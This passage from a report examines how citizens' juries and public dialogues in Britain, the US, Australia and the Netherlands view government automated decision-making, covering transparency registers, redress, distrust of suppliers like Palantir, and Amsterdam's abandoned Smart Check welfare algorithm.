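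None of the three gives people a right to negotiate a decision. A tenant may get an official to review the case, but if the rules contain no exception for hardship, the official can correctly uphold the refusal.

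## What do they want to be told, and how do they want mistakes put right?

A tenant has to know that a computer had a part in a decision before they can ask an official to review it. In the dialogue that BritainThinks ran for the British government in 2021, participants wanted to be told briefly that a computer was involved, what the system was for and how to contact someone. They also wanted public bodies to publish everything else about the system, although they expected to read the details only if something went wrong. Britain has since set up a public register that meets much of the demand for publication but doesn't notify anyone. Lay deliberators have said less about redress, which means challenging a decision, getting it corrected and having harm made good. They wanted appeals and someone to be held responsible for harm, but didn't settle how people would get wrong data corrected or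 lost money back.

### Parking, policing and recruitment

The dialogue ran from 9 April to 7 May 2021, and 32 of the 36 recruits completed it. According to the CDEI, the government body that commissioned the work, the three cases were meant to test a range of emotional responses.

| Case | What the system does | Average trust, out of 10 | How participants wanted to hear about it |
|---|---|---|---|
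| Parking | A camera reads number plates, and the system alerts a traffic warden to cars without a permit or online payment | 7.5 | A sign at the entrance, with a QR code and a phone number |
| Policing | Software uses past crime data to predict when and where a force will need officers | 4.7 | Leaflets and radio, with a link to the force's website |
| Recruitment | Software transcribes and scores video interviews, to choose whom a public employer should meet | 3.9 | A notice in the job application, then an email on how the software assessed them |

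Trust depended on how much harm people expected. Participants saw a parking ticket as a familiar nuisance. Recruitment software could deny someone a job, and it could shut out whole groups if it had cultural biases. Policing felt remote from most participants' lives, and the software only decided where to send patrols. Their fairly relaxed view of it therefore can't be assumed to apply to tools like HART, which gave individuals a risk category. BritainThinks describes the policing risk as low in its text but medium in a diagram.

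In the first phase, each participant discussed one case and what they would expect to know about it. In the second, they ranked nine categories of information and compared ways of presenting them. In the third, small groups designed the sample notices, and everyone then commented online on the results.

Participants also looked at real examples from Helsinki and New York. They liked Helsinki's online register, which gives a short summary of each system and lets readers click for more, and wanted one like it in Britain. Most thought New York's version, a long table in a downloadable document, was meant for academics.

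### What they ranked highest

Participants wanted full information but found too much of it overwhelming, so they divided it into two tiers. A public body would give people the first tier before or when they encountered the system. It would put the second on a website where anyone could look it up, with a phone line for people who aren't online.

The first tier has three items, in this order: a description of the algorithm, its purpose, and how to get more information or ask a question. The second tier has ten items, and the table compares their order with the ranking that 33 participants gave midway through.

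| Final order | Information | Rank midway (average score, out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Description: how the algorithm works | 1st (7.21) |
| 2 | Purpose: why the body uses it | 2nd (7.18) |
| 3 | Contact: how to ask questions or raise concerns | 6th (4.42) |
| 4 | Data privacy: what happens to personal data | Not on the list |
| 5 | Data sets: what data the algorithm uses | 5th (5.12) |
| 6 | Human oversight: who is responsible | 7th (3.88) |
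| 7 | Risks | 3rd (5.82) |
| 8 | Impact: who will be affected | 4th (5.70) |
| 9 | Commercial information and third parties | 9th (2.15) |
| 10 | Technicalities | 8th (3.52) |

The contact category rose from sixth to third in the ranking after people discussed it in groups. One participant said, "I need to know who to contact if it goes wrong". The category also included details of how to appeal, so its rise suggests that people wanted to act on the information as well as read it.

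Risks fell from third to seventh because participants disagreed about whether people should be told about them. Many wanted to know the risks, especially when a lot was at stake, but others thought a list of risks would frighten people needlessly. BritainThinks describes one woman, Anita, whose trust in the policing system fell from 7 to 5 over the dialogue. She wondered why such an important change had risks at all. Another participant, Peter, saw his trust in the same system rise from 4 to 7 as he learned more about it. If a system has serious risks, a fall in trust like Anita's may be a reasonable response, so a public body shouldn't judge a notice only by whether it reassures people.

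Participants probably cared about accuracy more than the bottom ranking of "technicalities" suggests. BritainThinks put accuracy and failure rates in that category, along with how often someone checks the system. Participants had asked at the start for evidence from pilot studies that an algorithm worked, and many assumed that the public sector couldn't afford good technology. Commercial information also ranked near the bottom, although some participants wanted it up front in the policing case.

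BritainThinks concludes that the second tier is probably enough for low-stakes systems. But even in the parking case, participants felt strongly that they had a right to know about the algorithm. They wanted a sign at the entrance and were willing to look up the rest themselves.

### Why publish what few people will read?

People can reasonably demand information they don't plan to read, because they can't know in advance which part they will need. A driver with a wrong ticket needs a phone number, and a rejected applicant needs the criteria. One participant wanted the information available so that, if something happened, people could see whether they had the right to complain.

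Published information can also protect people who never read it. Participants expected journalists, researchers and charities to go through the details and raise concerns on the public's behalf. This idea developed late. Midway through, BritainThinks asked 32 participants what mattered most, and only three chose access to detailed information for experts. Twenty-two chose information for individuals about decisions that directly affect them, of whom 12 wanted it simple and ten wanted it detailed and technical. Some changed their minds in the last phase, when they had to design the notices and realised how little of the material they would read.

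The prediction that people won't read the details is uncertain. Three of the four participants BritainThinks profiles said at the end of the dialogue that they were likely to look up more about an algorithm if they knew a public body was using it. By then they had spent over five hours on the subject, so they were not typical of the public. Figures on how many people visit a register would be better evidence than either prediction.

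Experts also can't catch every error. A journalist might discover that a benefits algorithm makes more mistakes about one group than another, but couldn't know that a particular claimant's file contains the wrong income. Only the claimant can spot that, and only after learning that the algorithm exists and what data it used.

### What Britain now publishes

The CDEI had already recommended that the government require public bodies to publish information on the algorithms behind significant decisions about individuals. The dialogue then helped shape the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government launched in November 2021. Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* describes the standard's two tiers, a concise summary and a much more detailed record.

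The standard was voluntary until February 2024, when the government made it compulsory for central departments. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) also covers other central bodies that serve or deal with the public, such as the prison and probation service. Departments and these bodies must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that interacts with the public directly. This includes pilots and tools that only assist an official. In February 2025, the government added the requirement to its controls on digital spending, as reported in PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025).

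Making the records compulsory raised their number from six to 59 in about a year, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). They cover systems ranging from the Met Office's supercomputer for weather forecasts to a tool that helps Camden Council find tenants who are falling behind on rent. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports a total of 125 by April 2026.

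Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that by the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified as of March that year. Departments identify the tools themselves, so an outsider can't easily tell what they have missed. The promise to publish records also didn't cover tools departments adopted after March 2025 or tools used by the other central bodies.

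### How well does it meet their wishes?

The contents of a record are close to what participants asked for. According to the UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for officials filling in the records, the summary contains the tool's name, a short description, a web address and a contact email. The detailed part covers who is responsible, any supplier, the data, human review, appeals and risks. Officials can leave out details that would help people cheat the system, much as participants wanted the police to withhold their data from criminals.

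The main difference is in what "tier one" means. For the participants, it was a notice that reached the people affected, such as a sign or a letter. In the standard, it is the summary at the front of a record on the government's website, and the policy doesn't require a body to send it to anyone. A benefit claimant could be subject to a fully documented algorithm and never find out. BritainThinks predicted in 2021 that a repository alone would have little effect on public knowledge or trust because few people would know to look for it.

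The standard is also not compulsory for many of the bodies people deal with most often. The mandate does not cover English councils or local police forces, and so excludes two of the dialogue's three cases. It covers the third only if the employer is a central government body. Of the two tools that Nesta's participants assessed, Consult fits the policy's own example of software that summarises consultation responses, while Magic Notes, which councils use, does not need a record.

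The guidance only partly meets the participants' wishes for contact details. It recommends a team email address, so that messages still arrive after someone leaves. The participants also wanted a phone number, and some wanted to know who was personally responsible. The detailed part of the record lists a senior owner, but this can be a job title rather than a person's name.

Each record has a field for appeals, but filling it in doesn't give anyone a new right. If officials think their tool needs no appeal process, they can write a sentence explaining why. In the guidance's example, a fictional algorithm allocates school places, and parents can appeal to an official within two weeks. They are likely to succeed only if they show that the council applied its admissions criteria wrongly, not if they argue that the criteria are unfair.

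The government is still working on the standard. The Government Digital Service says it analysed published records in March 2026 to assess their effect on public understanding and trust. The records alone can't show this effect, because it depends on whether anyone affected has seen them. Tennison (2026), in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, says a new panel of outside experts may advise ministers on how to make transparency effective. Gavin Freeguard of the campaign group Connected by Data told the Open Government Partnership that the records are welcome but not enough to earn trust. He wants governments to ask communities what limits they would put on AI.

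The government has separately recognised that publication doesn't settle what happens when a decision is wrong. Open Government Partnership's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability (UK0100)* describes an open government commitment to help ensure that citizens have clear and effective ways to challenge decisions made with advanced algorithms. Civil society groups had raised concerns about how people would do this.

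### Who should answer for the harm?

The US Public Assembly on High Risk AI discussed responsibility more directly than most of the British groups. Its 40 members met online in October 2023. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the organisers planned about 40 hours of work and offered payment, laptops and childcare help so that people could afford to take part. They sent a survey to randomly selected adults, then used an algorithm to choose a balanced group from those who volunteered.

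The early plan left out systems that use administrative data, the records that agencies collect when they run public services, but the organisers had added them by October. Of the four kinds of system that members considered, these are the closest to decisions about benefits or parole. Zhang, who led the project, reports members' conclusions about responsibility for AI systems in general, so it isn't clear whether they would have said the same about government systems alone.

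Members held individual users responsible for misusing a system, but more of them thought developers and the organisations using a system should be accountable when it causes harm. Most also wanted government agencies and the courts, not the developers, to decide who was at fault. Zhang doesn't give vote shares, so "most" could mean as few as 21 members.

Members' reluctance to let developers assign blame is understandable. A developer may know the most about how a system failed but also has the most to lose from the answer. A government agency that uses the system has the same conflict of interest, as a welfare department would if it had to assign blame for wrongly refusing a benefit. For government ADM, the assembly's preference makes sense only if a court or a separate agency with no stake in the system decides.

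Members also agreed that violating someone's human or civil rights is a serious harm even when the system is "technically correct". Zhang says this consensus arose among the members themselves. Suppose a system accurately applies a benefit rule that unlawfully excludes people of one nationality. An official checking its calculations would find no errors, but in the assembly's view the people excluded have still suffered a serious harm, and someone should answer for it.

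This goes further than the negotiability that Woodruff and colleagues found in their workshops. An exception may be enough for a tenant who can't pay the rent, but someone whose rights a rule violates needs the agency to change the rule for everyone. An appeal that mainly checks whether officials followed the criteria, as in the British school example, wouldn't help either of them.

### One wrong refusal, step by step

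In an invented case, Leila claims a housing benefit worth £90 a week. Software compares her claim with payroll records, which still list a job she left in March, and recommends refusal. An official approves the recommendation, although Leila is entitled to the money.

An applicant who is refused first needs to know that software was involved. If the refusal letter says only that she doesn't qualify, she may assume that an official considered her circumstances and that the rules exclude her. British law entitles her to a notice about automation only if the official's involvement wasn't meaningful, and she can't see how long the official spent on her file.

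Next, Leila needs the reasons. A participant in the BritainThinks dialogue complained about getting no explanation when financial support is refused: "All you get is a yes or a no." Telling Leila that her income is too high would be only slightly better. If the letter gave the income figure and the employer's name, she would recognise her old job immediately. She couldn't learn this from a register, which describes the tool and not her case.

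The benefits office can then correct her claim. But if the payroll record stays wrong, the software may refuse her again when she next applies. Data protection law in Britain and the European Union gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, though Leila might have to request the correction from a different organisation than the one that refused her.

She appeals and wins after 12 weeks, and the office pays her the £1,080 she should have had. The appeal corrects the decision, but she is still £85 worse off because she borrowed money for rent and paid interest and late fees while she waited. Other people with outdated payroll records may have had the same refusal and never appealed.

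| Step | Which deliberations asked for it | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that software was involved | BritainThinks dialogue, RSA jury | Whether a decision should stand if the agency gave no notice |
| Reasons for the decision | RSA jury; Manchester and Coventry juries, mainly for hiring and criminal justice | How much of a person's own data the letter should show |
| Correction of data | None in general, though social care users in Nesta's pilot wanted to review notes about themselves | Who corrects the original record, and how quickly |
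| Appeal | RSA jury, BritainThinks dialogue, Cambridgeshire dialogue | A deadline, payment during the wait, and who has to prove the mistake |
| Someone to answer for the harm | US assembly (Zhang), Cambridgeshire dialogue | How to divide responsibility between the agency and its supplier |
| Compensation | None | Who qualifies, for which losses, and who pays |
| Finding others with the same problem | None, though Cambridgeshire participants wanted honest reports of failures | Whether the agency must reopen old cases |

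The groups were clearest about the early steps, partly because organisers asked about them. BritainThinks asked what information people wanted, and the ICO's juries were about explanations. None of these groups had to decide what compensation Leila should get for her £85, so their silence on compensation doesn't mean they thought it unimportant. An agency could do everything the groups asked without compensating her.

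### What happened in Australia

Robodebt was a scheme that the Australian welfare agency Centrelink used in the late 2010s to recover supposed overpayments. It relied on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual earnings evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If the agency treated that average as real income, correct arithmetic would produce a false debt for the months without work.

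A Royal Commission found in 2023 that this use of averaging did not comply with social security law, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Correcting the arithmetic or the payroll data would not have helped, because the method itself was at fault. The case is a real example of the harm the US assembly had in mind, and it shows why agencies need to look for other victims when one person wins an appeal. The commission recommended clear routes to review and plain-language explanations on departments' websites, both of which lay deliberators in Britain had asked for.

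In October 2025, Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it.

A more recent tool has also caused complaints about redress. In November 2025, the government made an automated tool compulsory for deciding how much aged care funding a person gets. Human assessors collect the data but can't override the result. Some people whose health had worsened were put in a lower category when they asked for a reassessment. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate had passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not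 yet done so.

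## Why do they distrust private suppliers?

Lay deliberators have raised worries about profit, reuse of data, secrecy and dependence on one firm when suppliers (private companies) build, sell or run systems for government. They have also objected that someone harmed by a decision may not know whether to blame the supplier or the public body that bought the system. Most would still let companies take part if the public benefits and there are limits on what the companies can do. Much of the evidence comes from three English citizens' juries in 2021, which supported the NHS's pandemic data programmes but were very critical of the companies involved in one of them.

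### The pandemic data juries

In March 2020, the government suspended the usual duty of confidentiality so that health bodies could share patient records to deal with COVID-19. It hardly consulted the public. A year later, 54 people took part in three juries on the results, one drawn from all of England, one from Greater Manchester and one from Sussex. *The power and promise of transparency* (Laverty, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that the jurors broadly reflected England's population and its views on data sharing. Each jury met online for 36 hours over eight days, and jurors received £480. The witnesses included NHS staff, academics and a critic from the campaign group medConfidential.

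The jurors judged three programmes:

- The Summary Care Record, which shows health professionals key facts about a patient. The NHS added more details from GP records for over 50 million people without asking them.
- The COVID-19 Data Store and Platform, which brought patient data together using software from companies including Microsoft and Palantir, an American data firm. Jurors voted separately on two of its tools. The Early Warning System forecasts demand on the NHS, and the other tool helps manage vaccinations.
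- OpenSAFELY, built by a group including the University of Oxford, which lets researchers analyse GP records without downloading them.

Only the Early Warning System is close to automated decision-making, because its forecasts can inform decisions about resources. The juries are therefore better evidence of how people view companies that handle public data than of how they view companies whose software assesses individuals.

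The jurors' own reports give the votes. Both the Sussex and the national figures come from NIHR ARC-GM, a health research partnership that funded two of the juries. The Sussex figures are from its *Data Sharing in a Pandemic Citizens' Juries* (2021).

| Programme | Supported its introduction: national jury (17 voters) | Supported its introduction: Sussex jury (18 voters) | Would continue it as long as it is valuable: Sussex jury |
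|---|---|---|---|
| Summary Care Record additions | 17 | 17 | 12 |
| Data Store and Platform | 15 | 15 | 7 |
| Early Warning System | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Vaccination tool | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| OpenSAFELY | 17 | 18 | 14 |

In Greater Manchester, 16 of the 18 jurors supported the Summary Care Record additions, and 16 supported the Data Store, according to NIHR ARC-GM.

Jurors also voted on the best reasons for and against each programme, and each juror could cast several votes. In Sussex, the top reason against the Data Store was the involvement of companies with "dubious reputations" and unpublished contracts. It received 18 votes, although 15 of the 18 jurors supported the programme. Jurors evidently thought the programme was worthwhile but saw the companies' involvement as a serious flaw.

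A clear benefit and a safe design seem to have mattered more to the Sussex jurors than who owned the software. OpenSAFELY did better partly because a university helped build it, but the jurors gave only seven votes to its academic base and four to its independence from companies such as Palantir and Microsoft. They gave 17 to the fact that researchers could use it without moving or downloading the data. The vaccination tool was nearly as popular as OpenSAFELY, even though it ran on the platform whose suppliers the jurors disliked.

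### What they object to

The RSA's jurors asked in 2018 who would profit from automated decisions. The same concern came up in a much larger deliberation in May 2024, when 120 people in four English towns and cities spent 15 hours discussing health data. NHS England's *National engagement on data* (2025) reports that participants still feared data breaches and unscrupulous behaviour by people trying to make money when the deliberation ended. They assumed that the NHS put patients first and that businesses might not. Some were surprised to learn that GPs are contractors and not part of the NHS, which made them less sure of GPs' motives. This suggests that a commercial relationship can arouse suspicion even without wrongdoing.

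Reuse of data is a separate worry, because a company could be paid fairly for one job and then use the data for another. The RSA's jurors feared that their health data would reach insurers. In Greater Manchester, nine votes went to the concern that the expanded Summary Care Record might be used for other purposes, such as commercial exploitation. A similar concern got 13 votes in Sussex.

Jurors' complaints about secrecy were mostly about the companies' role, less about how their software worked. The national jury wanted to know whether the companies only stored the data or also built models with it, and why any of the data went abroad. One Sussex juror thought that anyone who wouldn't publish such information must be hiding something. The suspicion is understandable, but a company may keep a document private to protect its prices or its security. Publishing the contract without the price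 and security details would show whether the company is allowed to reuse the data.

The national jury worried about dependence on one firm and gave 12 votes to concerns about the Data Store's reliance on international companies. Jurors feared that this would give financial interests too much influence and make it unclear who owned the data. A public body that can't easily change supplier is also in a weak position when the company raises its prices or wants new rights over the data.

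The objection about responsibility stems partly from the number of organisations that handle the data. Laverty and colleagues observed that this number alarmed jurors, many of whom wanted the work brought back "in-house" so that the NHS alone would answer for it. One said, "I don't know these companies, so I just have to trust the NHS." Another believed that foreign companies didn't have to obey British law. In fact, British data protection law covers work that a company does on the NHS's behalf, though it can be harder to enforce against a company based abroad.

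Bringing the work in-house is difficult too. Witnesses told the jurors that the NHS used outside firms partly because of the limits of its own analysts. The NHS had also tried to build a contact-tracing app itself, then abandoned it for outside providers after a pilot raised security and data protection concerns.

### Palantir and the NHS

Palantir later won a £330 million contract to build the NHS's Federated Data Platform, which connects data from across the health service in England. The company also works for American immigration enforcement and the Israeli military. The BMJ's *Palantir* reports that MPs have called on the government to scrap the deal.

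A panel of patients and members of the public that advises on health data discussed the platform on 30 June 2026, with 12 public members present. According to NHS England's *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel minutes and action notes* (2026), they broadly supported the platform's aims, but Palantir remained their biggest concern. They had unresolved worries about its political context, how the NHS had chosen it, and "vendor lock-in", where leaving a supplier becomes too costly or difficult. The minutes don't show how many members would have ended Palantir's contract, because the panel was there to review draft messages to the public.

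The members found the draft messages too long and full of jargon, and recommended explaining everyday benefits such as fewer cancelled appointments. They were also concerned about a false claim on social media that people could keep their data off the platform by using the national opt-out. Simpler messages could correct that claim, but they wouldn't make it easier for the NHS to stop using Palantir.

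Louis Mosley, who leads Palantir in Britain and Europe, told a House of Commons committee that the company helps customers organise data they already hold and then apply AI to support decisions. If so, Palantir makes its money by selling software and services, unlike a drug company that pays to study patient records. This might reassure people who fear that their data will be sold, but it does not address lock-in, because a company can become indispensable without owning any of the data.

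### Questioning a company in person

Residents of Greater Manchester could put their concerns directly to companies through the People's Panel for AI. The panel grew out of roadshows that began in July 2022 and were aimed at communities that technology developers seldom hear from. Latham and Crockett (2023) say in *Peoples Panel for Artificial Intelligence* that neither of the two communities involved had worked with the research and development sector before. Manchester Metropolitan University, which ran the project, says nine residents joined the panel and had two days of training.

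The residents learned consequence scanning, a method for identifying a product's intended and unintended consequences and deciding which good ones to focus on and which bad ones to reduce. Crockett, Latham and colleagues describe a typical two-hour session in *Building Trust*. A company or research team presented its product for 20 minutes and answered questions. The residents then discussed the consequences among themselves for 25 minutes, and their chair reported back. The presenters could reply on the spot and later received the panel's questions and suggestions in writing.

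One of the companies, HD Labs, which builds digital tools for public services, presented an automated part of a new product. Another, Synectics Solutions, presented an established system that detects financial fraud. Crockett and colleagues describe the method and the companies' reactions in more detail than the changes residents asked each company to make. In general, the panel wanted companies to explain their products, consider everyone who might be affected and reduce the harms it had identified. A consultant at HD Labs praised the residents' ideas for reducing risk and improving the product.

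Crockett and colleagues report that 57 percent of respondents said the panel had influenced their ethical practices and product design. This probably means four people out of seven, since there were only four sessions, with up to three business representatives at each. The companies had also volunteered to be questioned, which a supplier with something to hide would be less likely to do, and employees of both are among the paper's co-authors. Even so, the panel shows that residents with two days' training can question a supplier in enough depth to be useful. A government could make such a session a condition of its contracts, so that reluctant companies had to attend too.

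### Is the problem companies or their terms?

Deliberators trust companies less than charities or universities, but few want to exclude them altogether. Between November 2025 and January 2026, another national deliberation considered linking health records with other data. It recruited 133 people and gave them 18 hours over five sessions. Many participants were uncomfortable with private companies using health data, but NHS England's *Cohort 4 report* says most found it acceptable if the public benefit was great enough. Participants concluded that any type of organisation should be able to apply, and that an independent national body should judge each case.

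The 2024 participants also broadly supported charging researchers for access to health data, and wanted the NHS to reinvest any surplus. Most did not regard this as "selling" their data. They had already discussed safeguards at length, which probably made them more comfortable with charging. In a separate survey of about 4,000 adults who had received only basic information, 30 percent thought it wrong for the NHS to make money this way, and 44 percent disagreed.

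Learning more can make people more trusting or less. The share of the 2024 participants who said they were very unlikely to opt out of data sharing rose from 33 to 73 percent, though the number who were very likely to opt out also grew, from four people to eight. By contrast, Laverty and colleagues found that the 2021 jurors became more distrustful as they learned more. Those jurors were discovering changes the government had already made without telling most people, which may explain some of the difference.

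Much of the distrust extends to government. The pandemic jurors often called the government incompetent, and some suspected that it would use the emergency to keep its new powers. Across the three juries, only one juror, in Sussex, wanted the responsible minister or organisation to decide the future of the Summary Care Record additions. In New Zealand, many participants distrusted the government agencies, so replacing a company with a government team would solve little for them.

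Participants in the 2021 transparency dialogue ranked commercial information ninth out of ten categories, which suggests that people don't always think about suppliers. However, they were ranking what they wanted to be told, and someone may not need a supplier's name on a parking sign but still want limits on what that supplier can do. The pandemic jurors also had more reason to think about suppliers, because they had heard about particular companies and their access to medical records.

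Deliberators suggested many terms that would make them more comfortable with a supplier:

| Term | Who asked for it | Objection it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a public tender | Sussex jury | Secrecy |
| Say what each company does with the data and why any goes abroad | National jury | Secrecy |
| Get new approval for any new use | 2025–26 deliberation | Reuse |
| Allow only named, trained people to use the data, in a secure environment and for a limited time | 2025–26 deliberation | Reuse |
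| Return any money made from the data to the NHS | 2024 deliberation, some Greater Manchester jurors | Profit |
| Prefer a non-profit supplier | Sussex jury | Profit |
| Audit the system after the pandemic, with a view to moving the software in-house | Sussex jury | Dependence |
| Penalise misuse, up to withdrawing access to the data | 2025–26 deliberation | Responsibility |

The Sussex jurors also suggested using British companies and, separately, a "well-known brand". These preferences can conflict, since many of the best-known technology companies are American. The jurors made these suggestions when asked how to build trust and improve the programmes, and did not promise to support any company that met them.

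Some of the terms would also need adapting. The NHS can reinvest what researchers pay for data, but it pays Palantir for a service. Concern about profit then becomes a question of whether the price is fair, and value for money was one of the main themes in the feedback NHS England received about the platform. To allow for moving the software in-house later, the contract would need to give the NHS, from the start, the right to keep using the software or to take its data elsewhere in a usable form, because the supplier has little reason to offer this once hospitals depend on the software.

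No contract term would satisfy someone who objects to Palantir because of its work for the Israeli military. The NHS could meet that objection only by choosing another supplier, which lock-in would make harder.

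## When do they reject a system outright?

Lay groups rarely reject a whole system outright. When they do, changes to the system may not satisfy them, just as better contract terms would not satisfy someone who objects to Palantir's military work. Among the main cases, only Amsterdam's Participation Council formally told a government to stop. In March 2022, it advised the city to drop Smart Check, an algorithm for choosing which benefit applications to investigate. Groups that discussed policing objected strongly to facial recognition but mostly asked for strict rules. The Amsterdam council may have been different because it represented the people Smart Check would score, because it was judging one real system, or because Smart Check was meant to detect wrongdoing.

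### The benefits scandal

The Participation Council gave its advice soon after a national scandal. In 2019, it emerged that the Dutch government had been using an algorithm to create risk profiles for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Many families fell into debt, and the whole government resigned in 2021. *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), a University of Amsterdam interview, explains that dual nationality was one reason officials treated a parent as high risk.

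### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam began designing an algorithm called Smart Check in 2019 and wanted to avoid the same mistakes. A caseworker reads every welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped Smart Check would send fewer people to the investigators and find more real errors among them. It projected that this would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

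The algorithm gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Its designers chose a type of model that lets people see how each characteristic affects the score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

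Smart Check therefore had much of what other groups had asked for, including an explainable model, human review and a public record. So the Participation Council can't have rejected it mainly for a lack of safeguards, which was what worried the RSA's jurors.

### What the council objected to

City staff presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021 and held two more meetings with it. Members wanted to know whether the system would help or harm them. Their letter of March 2022 concluded that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". As openresearch.amsterdam summarises it, they had three objections:

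- Some of the variables, such as year of birth, were discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city could fix the first of these, and it removed age and several other variables. The council still stopped taking part.

The second objection was harder to answer. The council pointed out that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so the city would be scoring 100 people to find three. The city claimed that Smart Check was proportionate because a more accurate algorithm would put fewer honest people through an investigation. Both arguments can be right, since a system could halve the number of needless home visits and still treat every applicant as a suspect. But caseworkers already read every application, so the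 council's argument holds only if scoring people is worse than having an official read their forms.

Some opponents also worried about what officials would do with the score. Henk Kroon, an advocate at a union for welfare recipients, feared that they would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that mistakes would become harder to correct. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the project. He thought members were too emotional about the benefits system and were afraid of another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, partly agrees with him: "We distrusted it from the start." But the city's first tests supported one of the members' reasons for distrusting it.

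### Why the city went on

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. The city had tested its caseworkers' decisions as well as the algorithm's, which few governments do before they introduce a system, and had found evidence that the caseworkers were biased.

The first version of Smart Check was worse than the caseworkers in several ways. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by a group of investigative journalists, traces how the bias changed:

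| Who chose the applications | Groups more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, in tests | People without Dutch citizenship (by 30%), people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) and men |
| Corrected model, in tests | Western and non-Western nationals almost equal, but men and full-time parents still more likely |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

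To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the reverse for people whose applications had been fine. The city's tests then also showed that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. The city took these results as grounds for a pilot.

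"Wrongly flagged" has more than one meaning, and the city had to choose one. The figures that Lighthouse Reports gives for the first model show why this matters:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

The second row shows a bias against non-Dutch applicants, who were more likely to face a needless investigation. The third row shows a bias against Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The city chose to equalise the second row, which spreads needless investigations evenly. If the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, no model can equalise all these measures at once. Correcting the model for nationality also widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone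 else.

The council's third objection concerned this kind of choice. Deciding whose needless investigations matter most is a political question, but the city's elected councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt the city was informing them rather than asking for their approval.

### What the pilot found

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The system was biased again, but in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports also found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and that these investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem.

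The large number of investigations is easier to explain than the reversal of the bias. More than half of the past applications used to train the model had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 percent of people. A model trained on such a sample will flag too many people, and the city could have corrected this by raising the threshold above 0.56.

The city's research site describes Smart Check more favorably, reporting that it appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on this point because it published its data and code, while the city's page gives no figures. But the journalists could not run their tests themselves, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city ran the tests for them and could not fully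 reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### Why it ended, and what people concluded

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He had promised to prevent unintended discrimination and could not be certain of doing so. He later told councillors that an algorithm with enormous bias would have been very difficult to justify. The city council backed him in April 2024. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

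The Participation Council wanted the city to drop Smart Check, and the city did, but only partly for the council's reasons. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have continued, but the council would still have objected to scoring every applicant to find a small number of errors.

People involved in the project disagree about what it showed. De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, says of using AI to evaluate applicants, "We're not going to do that anymore." Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, is uneasy that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials.

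Van der Vliet would answer that the old system was discriminatory too, and that the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, endless paperwork and officials' distrust of the people they serve. For them, a choice between a biased algorithm and biased caseworkers left out the option of investigating people less.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, came closest to the council's view. He warned that correcting a model for one group could make things worse for a smaller group, such as migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also thought the city had not shown that the algorithm was useful enough to justify the risk. IJmker praised the officials' care but said that questions such as when profiling is justified are "something you cannot put into a checkbox".

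### Dutch policy in 2026

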